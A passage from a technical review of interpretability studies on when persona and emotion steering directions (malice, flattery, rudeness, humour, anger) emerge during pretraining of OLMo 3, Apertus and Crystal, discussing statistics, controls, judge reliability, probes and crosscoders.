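| 6.08 trillion (final base model) | +16.5* | +16.2* | +38.1* | +5.3* |

The steering effect for malice is close to its final strength almost from the start. It averages 15.5 both over the seven checkpoints from 12.6 to 83.9 billion tokens and over the eight later ones. For rudeness and flattery, much of the effect develops after the onset. Between the same two periods, the average rises from 19 to 29 for rudeness and from 12 to 23 for flattery.

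Flattery has the least consistent early results of the three. Its vector works at 12.6 billion tokens, but its effect is not significant at four of the next seven checkpoints. The effect then jumps from +7 at 210 billion tokens to +42 at 415 billion, and falls to +14 by 3 trillion.

Humour never exceeds +9. The researchers could extract a humour vector at 21, 29 and 42 billion tokens, but not at 38 billion. The failure at 38 billion probably occurred because very few continuations were near the filter's threshold, so whether any passed depended on chance. The model is unlikely to have lost a representation of humour and regained it within 13 billion tokens.

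### How much of the unevenness is noise

In a comparison of prompt formats, Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the effect of the malice vector on the final base model as +11.2, with a standard deviation of 26.5 between answers. In the checkpoint series, they measured +16.5 for the same model and the same kind of prompt. The difference suggests that repeating the measurement can change a result by roughly five points.

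The standard deviation suggests a similar margin. If all 200 continuations are independent, the standard error of the average is 26.5/√200, or 1.9 points. If the ten continuations of each prompt are nearly identical, the effective sample size is only 20, and the standard error is 26.5/√20, or 5.9 points. Sampling noise around a constant effect of about 15 could therefore explain most of the variation in the malice column, which runs from 9 to 20.

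The swings in flattery are harder to explain this way. They may come from how the vectors are extracted, since each checkpoint's vector is computed from whichever continuations passed the filter there. Extracting several vectors from the same checkpoint, with fresh continuations each time, would show how much of the variation comes from this step.

The standard deviation also gives some idea of how a modest average effect is spread across continuations. If one continuation in seven gained 75 points for malice and the others did not change, the mean would be 10.7 and the standard deviation 26.2, almost exactly what the researchers measured. Other patterns could produce the same two numbers, but the fit suggests that steering makes a minority of continuations plainly malicious and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

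### How the onset depends on the threshold

The p-values in the table are not corrected for the number of tests. Of the 58 tests, one for each base checkpoint and trait with a vector, 47 have p-values below 0.05. If none of the vectors had any effect, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance. So there is little doubt that these vectors can steer base models, but any single early result is less secure.

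The p-values at 12.6 billion tokens are 0.011 for malice, 0.005 for flattery and 0.010 for rudeness. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. None of the three results is significant after correcting for all 58 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0009, but all three are significant after correcting only for the four traits at this checkpoint, which lowers it to 0.0125.

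The milder correction seems more reasonable for testing whether steering works at all at 12.6 billion tokens, because this was the first checkpoint the researchers could test, not one they picked afterwards from a long list of failures. But the later checkpoints also matter for determining when a particular trait becomes reliable. The next table applies three criteria to the same results.

| Trait | First p below 0.05 | Start of an unbroken run below 0.05 | First p below 0.001 |
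|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | 12.6 billion | 12.6 billion | 37.7 billion |
| Malice | 12.6 billion | 29.4 billion | 62.9 billion |
| Flattery | 12.6 billion | 126 billion | 415 billion |
| Humour | 29.4 billion | 2.97 trillion | 5.93 trillion |

Even the strictest criterion puts the onset for rudeness and malice at around 1% of pretraining or earlier. Depending on the criterion, the onset ranges from 0.2% to 7% of pretraining for flattery, and from 0.5% to the end of pretraining for humour. The 0.5% figure for humour is not very credible, because it depends on a two-point effect at 29.4 billion tokens, and the next vector the researchers could extract had a slightly negative effect.

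A stricter criterion also favours traits with large effects, because a weak effect needs more data to reach the same p-value. Humour's date in the last column is late partly because its effect is small. With ten times as many continuations, the same vectors might pass much earlier.

### What the steered text looks like

Moskvoretskii and colleagues give examples from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens. In one prompt, Alex has to deal with business competitors. Without steering, the model writes that he would produce things nobody else could. With the malice vector, it writes that the only way to get rid of the competitors is to kill them, and Alex then does so. The judge gave the steered text 89.5 for malice and 61.6 for coherence.

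The flattery examples are less convincing. In one, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. In the steered continuation, Alex is told that it was, and the text then describes how happy his clients are and how much they love him. In another, someone asks Alex to assess an overly optimistic plan, and the model writes that Alex had the greatest potential for achievement. The judge scored these 79.2 and 77.1. But in both, Alex mainly receives approval, whereas the study's definition requires him to tell others what they want to hear. The vector at this stage might represent praise and good feeling more than flattery.

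The two humour examples scored just under 40. In one, a character keeps smiling during a confused conversation about an icebox. In the other, the inventor of the internet is a well-known troll called Squid. Both are only mildly playful, so the judge's lower scores seem about right.

These are selected examples, and the averages at the same checkpoint are modest. At 21 billion tokens, neither the malice effect (p = 0.086) nor the flattery effect (p = 0.186) is significant. Some steered continuations clearly express malice this early, but the examples don't show that most do.

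### Controls

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs the text it generates, and a judge might mistake strange or broken text for malice. To rule this out, Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the steering with two kinds of control vector, added at the same layer and scaled to the same length. They tested all four traits at five OLMo 3 checkpoints, with three random seeds for each control.

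One control is a random direction, which is nearly at right angles to the persona vector, so almost none of the push goes towards the trait. For the other control, the researchers take the same continuations used for the real vector, flip each one's label ("expresses the trait" or "expresses the opposite") with probability one half, and recompute the difference of means.

The small example from the start of the report shows the effect. The malicious continuations had mean activations (6, 3, 1) and (4, 5, 3), the kind ones had (2, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 1), and the persona vector was (4, 3, 0). Suppose the continuation at (4, 5, 3) is labeled kind and the one at (2, 0, 3) is labeled malicious. The "malicious" mean becomes (4, 1.5, 2), the "kind" mean becomes (2, 3.5, 2), and the difference is (2, −2, 0). Its cosine similarity with the real persona vector is only 0.14, although both come from the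 same four texts.

Both controls had effects near zero. Wherever a real vector existed, its effect was three to ten times as large. In the malice tests, disturbing the model did not by itself produce text the judge called malicious. In the flattery tests, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, so the disturbance works against the real vectors' effect and cannot explain it.

The controls show that the difference between the two sets of text matters, but not which part of it matters. Malicious text also tends to be darker and more dramatic than kind text. Shuffling the labels removes these differences along with the difference in malice, so a vector for dark, dramatic writing would pass the same test. The praise-filled examples at 21 billion tokens suggest this is a practical concern. A stricter control would extract a vector from texts that differ in mood but not in anyone's intentions,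 such as accounts of accidents and of lucky escapes, and measure how much it raises the malice score.

### Human and model judges

Every number in the steering table depends on GPT-4.1-mini's scores. The two human raters agreed with it about 91% of the time overall. Agreement was highest for malice and rudeness, at 93% for one rater and 97% for the other on both traits, and lowest for humour, at 87% and 86%. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the weakness of the humour results, though a difference of this size could not make a large effect look small.

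The human check left out borderline scores. This is less of a limitation if steering works by making a minority of continuations plainly malicious, since people and the judge agree on those. The omission matters more for the filter because its cutoff is a score of 50.

The researchers also repeated the extraction with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each of the four traits, the vector based on its scores had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the original. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash also scored the steered text for malice, steering raised the final base model's average from 2.2 to 10.4, an increase of 8.2 points, compared with 11.2 under GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges could still make the same mistakes, such as scoring praise as flattery. The finished base model's text is also easier to score than that of a checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens, which is often barely coherent.

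### Apertus

Persona vectors also work in Apertus, a second model family, but we can't tell when they first worked because the first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, almost 17 times as many as OLMo 3 had processed when its vectors first worked. All three traits with tabulated results already had a vector by then. The effects were +10.9 for malice, +8.5 for flattery and +22.9 for rudeness, and only the flattery effect was not significant (p = 0.068).

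The results for malice and rudeness were significant at all 15 Apertus checkpoints. The results for flattery were not significant at five of them, including one at 7.65 trillion tokens, halfway through the run. Since the flattery results are also irregular in OLMo 3, the irregularity may come more from the trait or its prompts than from any one model.

The strongest malice effect, +43.8, came at the second checkpoint, after 420 billion tokens, compared with +32.0 at the end. The effect also rose from +14.5 at 4.2 trillion tokens to +32.9 at 6 trillion, but the researchers changed c from 0.2 to 0.5 at that point, so the rise is not good evidence that the direction became stronger.

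Effect sizes also can't be compared between the two families. Steering Apertus toward rudeness with c = 0.15 had about as much effect as using c = 0.5 in OLMo 3, and the steering was applied at a different layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that humour was easier to steer in Apertus, although few prompted continuations passed the filter until late in the run. A low pass rate therefore doesn't imply that a model lacks a usable direction.

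Although toxic text was filtered out of the Apertus corpus, a malice vector worked at the first checkpoint, so the remaining data was enough for the model to learn one.

### Why the method gives a latest possible date

The persona-vector recipe requires a checkpoint to write coherent text that expresses the trait. At 4.2 billion tokens, OLMo 3 failed on coherence for all four traits. At 8.4 billion tokens, it could write coherent continuations about a malicious Alex, but they were not malicious enough to pass. The researchers had no vector to test in either case, so these checkpoints provide no evidence that a direction was absent.

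Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that earlier checkpoints may contain weaker precursors that their method can't detect. They call the first successful checkpoint a lower bound on when the representation emerges, though in training time it is an upper bound, because the representation could have emerged earlier.

Research on factual knowledge gives direct evidence that a linear representation can develop before the model's output reflects it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how an earlier generation of OLMo models represents facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. They approximated each type of fact by a single linear map, used the map to edit the model's representation of a musician, and checked whether the model then named the instrument they had chosen. For the relation between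 foods and their countries, such edits succeeded 65% of the time at a point in training when the model answered only 42% of questions correctly, even with five examples in the prompt. The gap closed with further training.

Conversely, a model can produce the right output without a single linear map that explains it. For the relation between stars and their constellations, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 84% of questions correctly, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. So a checkpoint that writes malicious text on request may not yet have a malice direction that works.

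During warm-up, Ettinger and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 steps. The two checkpoints without vectors are from steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the first with vectors is from step 3,000. If the rise was linear, the sum of the learning rates over all steps doubled between steps 2,000 and 3,000, while the number of tokens grew by only half. With a different warm-up, the model might have begun to write coherently, and so to yield vectors, at a different token count.

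Researchers could look for persona vectors earlier in pretraining by extracting them from text written by people instead of text the checkpoint generates. They could give the checkpoint at 4.2 billion tokens malicious and kind passages, average its activations over each set, and take the difference. They could then use the resulting vector to steer a later, more fluent checkpoint. They would need the untrained network as a comparison, because even random weights produce different activations for different words. Without that comparison, a vector that mostly separates insults from compliments might look like an early representation of character.

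The same problem limits what "latest possible date" means in the present study. If the vector at 12.6 billion tokens mainly represents dark or cheerful writing, then a direction for mood had formed by that point, but a direction for malice or flattery itself could have formed later.

### Are common, simple traits earlier?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that how early a trait forms depends on how common and how simple it is in the training data, which would explain why humour forms later than malice and rudeness. This is plausible, since a model could recognize much rudeness from vocabulary, while a joke often depends on setting up an expectation and then breaking it.

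However, the data provide only a weak test of it, because three of the four traits have the same onset, 12.6 billion tokens, and only humour came later. If one trait had been late for an unrelated reason, there would have been a one in four chance that it was humour.

The researchers also tested humour differently from the other traits. They used a smaller push at a different layer, the judging was least reliable for humour, and a limit of 64 tokens left little room for a joke. The smaller push can't be the whole explanation, because the same settings gave an effect of +23 after OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model also writes better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the direction itself.

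Under the stricter criteria for onset, the traits do appear at different times, with rudeness first, then malice, flattery and humour. This order fits the idea that simpler traits form first fairly well, because flattery requires some notion of what the listener wants to hear. But ranking the traits by how large and steady their early effects are gives the same order. Nobody had defined simplicity before seeing the results, either, so it is easy to find a reason for any order.

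Frequency is easier to define, but the study did not count how often each trait appears in OLMo 3's training data. Jokes may not be rarer on the web than flattery.

The work on facts shows what a proper test involves. Merullo and colleagues took 25 types of fact, with over 10,000 names and other terms, and searched about 2 trillion tokens of training data for sequences in which the two halves of a fact appeared together. They compared these counts with the success of their edits at eight checkpoints and found a correlation of 0.82. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a good linear representation consistently formed once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether this happened early or late in training. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 4,000. They left out associations that are not facts, such as the one between pilots and men, because these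 are much harder to count.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that a trait also needs about 1,000 examples. OLMo 3 processes 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens at each step, so it had processed about 1.5 million sequences by step 3,000. A trait present in one sequence in 1,500 would have reached 1,000 examples by then. All four traits, including humour, are probably more common than that, because each sequence holds several thousand words. If the guess is right, frequency would not explain why humour is late. It might not explain the failures at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens either, since a trait present in only about one sequence in 500 would have reached 1,000 examples by step 1,000.

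The guess could be badly wrong. A trait takes many forms, so it may need far more examples than a fact, which links two specific names. Also, the earliest checkpoint in the work on facts had already processed 41 billion tokens. A proper test would need dozens of traits, a classifier to count the passages that show each one, and a measure of simplicity chosen in advance, such as how well a program that only counts words can recognize the trait. OLMo 3's training data and its checkpoints every 4 billion tokens are public, so other researchers could run this test without training a new model.

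## Emotion steering in Crystal, where the onset is late

In Crystal, adding a direction for anger had no notable effect until the model had trained on nearly a trillion tokens. She et al. reported this in August 2025, nine months before the OLMo 3 study, in which the first persona vectors worked after about 1/77 as many tokens. The two experiments differ at almost every step, so the gap may be due more to their methods than to differences between the models.

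### How the experiment worked

She and colleagues studied anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. They used ChatGPT to write 1,500 short scenarios for these emotions, such as someone cutting in front of you in line without apologizing. Each prompt names an emotion, describes a scenario and ends with a request for the emotion's intensity. They paired prompts for the target emotion with prompts for a different one and drew 256 pairs per experiment. They used some of the pairs to extract a direction and the rest to test it.

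The direction is the first principal component of the last-token differences. At that token, the model has read about an event that would make someone angry and is about to give a rating, but it isn't writing anything angry. The prompts also name the emotion, so part of the difference may come from the words "anger" and "sadness" themselves.

The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before steering it, because the base model did not reply sensibly to messages. For example, it replied to an insult with news of an album by a New Zealand band. They describe the fine-tuning as one pass through a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens. But their listed settings, 260 iterations of four sequences of 512 tokens, add up to only about half a million. If the smaller figure is right, the checkpoints had very little practice at conversation. In the paper's example,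 the fine-tuned model thanks the user for the compliment after being called stupid.

To steer a checkpoint, they multiplied the direction by 40 and added it in each of the top ten of Crystal's 32 layers. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the answer, with 10 meaning as much emotion as in a steered answer from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned model.

Anger scores stayed flat until about 68% of training and then rose sharply, although the model could express anger on request well before that. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and the paper reports inconclusive results for these three even at the end of training.

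### What 68% means in tokens

The percentages appear to cover only the second of Crystal's training phases. The paper lists checkpoints at 7.00%, 13.99%, 20.99% and so on, and 15,000 steps is 7.00% of the 214,387 steps that Tao and colleagues give for that phase. CrystalChat also starts from the end of the second phase. The first phase used 345 billion tokens and the second 927 billion, so the onset for anger is at

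345 + 0.68 × 927 ≈ 975 billion tokens.

If the percentages covered the whole run instead, Crystal's onset would be at 933 billion tokens, which hardly changes the comparison. OLMo 3's onset was at 12.6 billion. Crystal's onset percentage, 68%, is more than 300 times OLMo 3's 0.2%, but its token count is about 77 times as large. Crystal's onset would fall about a sixth of the way through OLMo 3's run.

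On this reading, the Crystal series starts at 410 billion tokens, too late to detect an onset as early as OLMo 3's. The two results still conflict, because Crystal's anger direction had no notable effect between 410 and about 930 billion tokens, while OLMo 3's malice and rudeness vectors raised the judge's scores by 16 and 27 points at 415 billion.

### The detector score, entropy and cosine similarity

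She and her colleagues also wanted to predict from the activations alone when steering would work. They call their set of measures the Intervention Detector. Its main measure, the ID score, is the dot product of the emotion direction and the last-token activation on a test prompt, computed for each layer. For anger, the scores look like noise in every layer before 48% of the phase, or 0.79 trillion tokens. After 68%, the higher layers score above 0.8.

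The rise therefore coincides with the onset of steering, but it may not reflect better alignment. The paper's formula doesn't divide by the length of the activation, so the score would double if training doubled every number in the residual stream. Dividing by the length, or subtracting the score on prompts for other emotions, would help rule out growth in the activations as the cause.

Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread across layers. The researchers divide each layer's score by the total to get its share p, then compute −Σ p log p. If all 32 layers score the same, the entropy is 3.47. If ten layers score 0.8 and the others 0.1, it falls to 2.99, and if twenty layers reach 0.8, it rises to 3.21. Crystal follows roughly this course, and steering starts to work around the final rise. Entropy can therefore be fairly high both before and after the onset. The researchers say they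 don't intend it to date the onset precisely.

They also compared the directions from different checkpoints at layer 28. Near the point where steering began to work, the cosine similarity between them dropped suddenly, and it dropped earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. This suggests that the method had started to pick out a different direction, rather than that the same direction was getting stronger.

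### How principal components could create a sudden onset

Principal component analysis can produce this kind of switch even when the underlying improvement is gradual. Suppose four pairs of prompts give the differences (4, 3, 6), (4, 3, −6), (4, 3, 6) and (4, 3, −6), where the first two numbers reflect anger and the third is noise. The average difference is (4, 3, 0), which is the right direction.

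The first principal component is the direction with the largest sum of squared readings. The sum is 4 × 5² = 100 along the anger direction and 4 × 6² = 144 along the noise direction, so the method returns (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to anger and useless for steering. If the noise shrinks from 6 to 4, its sum falls to 64 and the method returns the anger direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0), which the average difference gives in both cases.

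A modest fall in noise has produced a sharp onset, and the cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' directions is 0. (The example leaves out a step. Standard software subtracts the mean first, which would leave only the noise here. Researchers can avoid this by swapping the order of the prompts in a random half of the pairs, but She and colleagues don't say whether they did, or how they chose between a component and its opposite.)

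Their appendix provides some support for this explanation. Early in pretraining, the first component accounts for about as much of the variation as each of the next few, but later it dominates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also finds that directions steer better, and stabilize with fewer examples, when the differences from individual examples agree. If early Crystal checkpoints gave noisy differences, a few hundred pairs may have been too few.

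But the authors also report that difference-of-means vectors can give similar maps of ID scores. This counts against the explanation, because the maps should have differed if principal components had been failing where averages succeeded. The authors left for future work whether the two kinds of vector steer equally well.

### Factual tasks

The researchers repeated the experiment on four multiple-choice tests, measuring accuracy instead of using ChatGPT's rating. They paired questions followed by correct answers with questions followed by incorrect ones, extracted a direction, and checked whether adding it improved the model's accuracy. At early checkpoints, adding the direction lowered accuracy.

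| Test | Steering first improves accuracy | Largest jump in ID score between layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 65% | 63% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 90% | 93% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 98% | 100% |

The right-hand column gives another of the detector's measures, the checkpoint where the score differs most between neighbouring layers. It closely matches the onset of steering. But three of the four onsets are near the end of training, where any measure that grows over time would also peak, so only OpenBookQA is a demanding test.

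The late dates may also have more to do with the multiple-choice format than with facts. She and colleagues read the model's answer from the relative scores of the four options. Tao and colleagues found that Crystal scored 25.7% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, at the end of the first phase, which is hardly better than guessing, and 48.4% at the end of the second. Steering could not reliably improve answers while the model was still learning to choose among options. The added vector is also the same for every question, so it can't contain the right answer to any of them. We can therefore learn little from these results about when a direction for anger forms.

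### Differences between the two experiments

| | OLMo 3 persona vectors | Crystal emotion directions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | malice, flattery, rudeness, humour | six emotions |
| Source text | the model's own continuations, filtered by a judge | ready-made prompts, unfiltered |
| Activation | average over generated tokens | last token of the prompt |
| Direction | difference of means | first principal component |
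| Strength | a fixed share of the typical activation length | a fixed multiple, 40 |
| Layers steered | one, in the middle or slightly later | the top ten |
| Checkpoint | base model as released | fine-tuned on dialogue |
| Training data at this stage | mostly web text | 63% code |
| Test of success | average effect with p below 0.05 | notable rise in ChatGPT's rating |

Any of these differences could contribute, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The papers' appendices give some evidence about several of them.

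### The strength of the push

The fixed steering strength is the most plausible cause. A multiple of 40 could be too weak at one checkpoint and strong enough to garble the text at another, and the judge would find little anger in either case. She and colleagues report this value inconsistently. They state in their method section that they used 40 for all experiments, but in their limitations section they write that the strongest effects came at about 10 for Crystal and 3 for Amber. They mention that the two models' activations may differ in scale but did not investigate this.

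Examples from the finished CrystalChat show how sensitive the results are.

| Emotion | Little or no effect | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | last 3 layers at 40 | last 7 layers at 40 |
| Happiness | last 7 layers at 40 | last 11 layers at 40 |
| Sadness | last 7 layers at 40 | last 13 layers at 80 |

Steering 15 layers at strength 60 with the happiness direction made the model repeat fragments about sharing and sunshine. These thresholds are rough, because there is only one answer for each setting and the paper mislabels the anger examples as sadness. Even so, they suggest another reason anger came first. With the same steering strength for every emotion, anger would cross its threshold before sadness even if training had strengthened both directions at the same rate.

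The effect of steering strength on the date of onset is harder to judge. If Crystal's activation lengths varied mostly early in pretraining, as OLMo 3's did, they may have settled by 410 billion tokens, where the checkpoint series starts. But the Apertus checkpoints that needed weaker steering, even after rescaling, had been trained on at least 210 billion tokens, so a strength chosen on the finished Crystal model could have been too high for its earlier checkpoints. She et al. don't publish Crystal's activation lengths or test random vectors of the same size, though both would be easy to do with the public checkpoints.

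### The recipe and the choice of layers

Extracting a direction with a different recipe doesn't by itself prevent it from steering the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted malice vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another. Each still steered the final OLMo 3 base model in all three formats, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not quite significant. But all three came from text the model had written in character, and a last-token direction from a request for a rating could differ from them much more.

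She et al. checked the recipe in two ways in the Crystal paper. They compared token positions for happiness and found the highest ID scores at the last few tokens of the prompt. They also tried a different style of prompt pair for refusal and got a similar map of scores. Both checks used the detector score rather than the effect of steering, so they don't show whether another recipe would have worked earlier.

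Filtering is an unlikely cause. ChatGPT wrote the Crystal scenarios, so they were equally clear at every checkpoint and there was no garbled text to remove.

The choice of layers might help explain why Crystal could express anger before anyone could steer it towards anger. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that a model can represent a concept along a direction that doesn't favour any of the corresponding words. The step from the last activation to token probabilities is nearly linear, so the effect of adding a direction depends on which words it favours at that step. For some concepts, a direction distinguished the two sides, but steering with it had an effect only at late layers, where it lined up with the output.

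Something similar could have happened during training. An early Crystal checkpoint might have had a direction that distinguished angry situations from sad ones but did not yet make angry words more likely. A prompt asking for anger can use the whole network, while a vector added in the top ten layers has few layers left to turn it into words. This would explain the late onset even if the model represented anger earlier. It is a guess, because the 2026 paper's evidence is about differences between layers, not between checkpoints.

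### Fine-tuning, code and the change of data

It is also unclear how much the fine-tuning mattered. She and colleagues ran two checks, neither of which involved emotions. They compared base and fine-tuned checkpoints only on ARC-Challenge, where fine-tuning added about 1.4 percentage points on average. For the factual tasks, they also tried learning rates ten times higher and lower, and the ID scores still rose over pretraining.

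The OLMo 3 results show that fine-tuning can hide a direction that works in the base model. Supervised fine-tuning cut the effect of steering towards rudeness from +38.1 to +2.5, while the effect for malice rose from +16.5 to +32.3. Rudeness is the closest of the four traits to anger, so fine-tuning on polite dialogues could have made anger harder to elicit in Crystal too. But CrystalChat had far more fine-tuning than the intermediate checkpoints and still became abusive when steered towards anger. Politeness training could therefore explain the late onset only if it suppressed anger in the less developed models but not in CrystalChat.

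Crystal trained on a large share of code, but a lack of ordinary text can't explain the gap. By 975 billion tokens, the model had trained on roughly 560 billion tokens of natural language, more than 40 times OLMo 3's total at its onset. The data mix also didn't change at 68%, because the switch to code came before the first checkpoint in the series.

The switch may have had a longer effect, though. Tao and colleagues report 42.8% on ARC-Challenge at the end of the first phase. In the appendix of She and colleagues, the base model scores 37.8% at the first checkpoint of the second phase and doesn't stay above 42.8% until 78% of the way through. The two papers report almost the same score at the end of the second phase, 47.4% and 47.3%, so they probably measured accuracy in the same way. Recovery on this test was slow, although Tao and colleagues describe the overall decline as slight and the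 recovery as swift. An anger direction could have worked late in the first phase, stopped working after the switch, and recovered around 68%. The emotion experiment doesn't appear to include any first-phase checkpoints, so it can't rule this out.

Amber provides some evidence against this explanation. Liu et al. shuffled all of its training data, about 23% of which was code, so the data mix didn't change during training. She et al. computed ID scores for Amber at every tenth of the run and report a pattern similar to Crystal's. If the patterns are similar, the late rise in scores doesn't depend on the switch to code. But they show only detector scores for Amber, not steering effects by checkpoint, so the late rise could equally come from something the two experiments share, such as the recipe.

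### Emotions, traits and weak effects

A difference between emotions and traits seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, because rudeness, the trait nearest to anger, had the strongest early effect in OLMo 3. Emotions might still become steerable later than traits, since they are usually passing reactions to events rather than settled dispositions like malice, and neither paper tests both.

The tests of success also differ. OLMo 3's first effects, of 10 to 17 points out of 100, would be only one or two points on ChatGPT's ten-point scale, and the Crystal paper gives no significance test for its emotion ratings, so it could have missed a weak early effect. In that case, the Crystal onset would mark when steering became strong, while the OLMo 3 onset would mark when it became detectable. This wouldn't fully explain the difference in onset, because by 415 billion tokens the rudeness effect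 in OLMo 3 was large enough to show on either scale.

### Replication

She, Li and colleagues published the conference version of the work, *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, in November 2025. No replication or direct critique seems to have been published since then. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't cite the Crystal study, so they don't explain why their onset is so much earlier.

The most useful replication would swap the methods between the two models. Researchers could extract anger from OLMo 3 with the Crystal recipe, and malice and rudeness from Crystal with the persona-vector recipe, including checkpoints from the first phase. If the persona vectors worked early in Crystal, the original method would explain the late onset. If they also failed until nearly a trillion tokens, Crystal's data or training would be the more likely cause. A smaller experiment could keep the original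 anger directions and vary only the steering strength at each checkpoint, which would test the most plausible cause without extracting new vectors.

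## What feature tracking in Pythia and earlier OLMo models shows

Methods that read a checkpoint's activations on human-written text can be used earlier in pretraining than steering can, even on an untrained network. Nobody appears to have traced a persona vector this way through Pythia, OLMo 1 or OLMo 2, but studies of moral language, sentiment, grammar and facts in these models give some idea of when a trait direction could form.

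### Probes for moral language and sentiment

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came closest to studying a trait. The study trained linear probes on 37 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or 76 billion tokens. Each probe classified sentences from nearly identical pairs. Onset is the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%. The baseline is a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, without a language model.

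| Probe | Example of the contrast | Word-only baseline | Onset | Tokens at onset | Accuracy at 76 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | step 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 98% |
| Moral context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 63% | step 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 77% |
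| Syntax | correct or scrambled word order | 59% | step 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 77% |

Probes can detect features earlier in pretraining than steering can. At 4.2 billion tokens, OLMo 3 could not yet write coherently enough for the persona-vector recipe. After the same amount of text, a probe on the smaller OLMo 2 model already separated positive from negative sentences 79% of the time.

But the 70% threshold is below the word-only baseline for the first two probes, so a classifier could pass it without any language model. The untrained network scored only about 59% on moral words, so training did make them easier to separate. Even so, these two dates are better evidence about vocabulary than about morality or mood. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the four onsets follow the exact order of the baselines, with the easiest vocabulary first.

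The moral-context probe is a better test, because the action stays the same and a fairly mild word changes its moral sense. But its date is less certain, ranging from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how the sentences were split between training and testing. To check that the probe detects more than particular words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three kinds of sentence pair and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy was 55% for the untrained network, 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000. The word-only classifier scores about 60% here. Something more general than a word list had therefore formed between roughly 4 and 19 billion tokens.

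Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context. I am less sure, because the probe could also succeed by detecting how pleasant the words are. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". If the model represents unpleasant words similarly, a probe trained on some of them will work on others. The word-only classifier can't generalize this way because it treats every word as unrelated to the rest. Some pairs don't fit this explanation, such as giving bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. Applying the sentiment probe, unchanged, to the moral pairs would help settle the question. The same check would be useful for the early malice vectors in OLMo 3, which might also represent mood.

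It is also unclear whether the model uses this information. In an exploratory test on OLMo 3, the layers where a probe best detected moral content were not the ones that most affected the output. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat this as an established result, because the test had no control and the best layer varied between runs.

The probes' accuracy on moral words stops rising after about 8 billion tokens, so it can't show later changes. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise each probe could tolerate. This tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of the drop came from a change in the scale of the activations. After rescaling by their typical size, the tolerance went from 13.8 to 15.0. A change of scale could also explain most of the late rise in the Crystal study's detector score.

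Sentiment would be a good choice for a fuller study. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several methods give nearly the same sentiment direction, including one that uses only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. Researchers could compute this direction at every Pythia checkpoint and add each version to the final model's activations. This would show how early the direction forms and whether it affects the text the model generates.

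### How a crosscoder works

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but training one on each checkpoint would produce separate lists of features that would be hard to match. In September 2025, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) addressed this problem with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a single dictionary of features fitted jointly to several checkpoints.

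1. Every checkpoint reads the same text, and the researchers record its activation a at one layer for each token.
2. An encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero.
3. Each checkpoint has its own vector d for each feature. Multiplying every feature's strength by its vector and adding the results, plus a constant, gives an approximation â of that checkpoint's activation.

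In its basic form, training minimizes

Σ ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f · ‖d‖

where the first sum runs over checkpoints, the second runs over checkpoints and features, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term puts a cost on long vectors. A feature's vector therefore shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activations.

Suppose one feature responds to insults, and its vectors at three successive checkpoints are (0, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their lengths are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the feature is absent at first and has half its final strength at the second checkpoint. The cosine similarity between the last two vectors is 0.36, so the feature's direction turned by about 69 degrees between those checkpoints. The same dictionary therefore shows both when the feature formed and how its direction changed.

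Ge and colleagues checked the vector lengths against ordinary probes and found that, across checkpoints, longer vectors went with lower probe error (average correlation −0.87). This supports using length to date a feature, but it also means that the date marks when the feature becomes decodable, not when it starts to influence the output.

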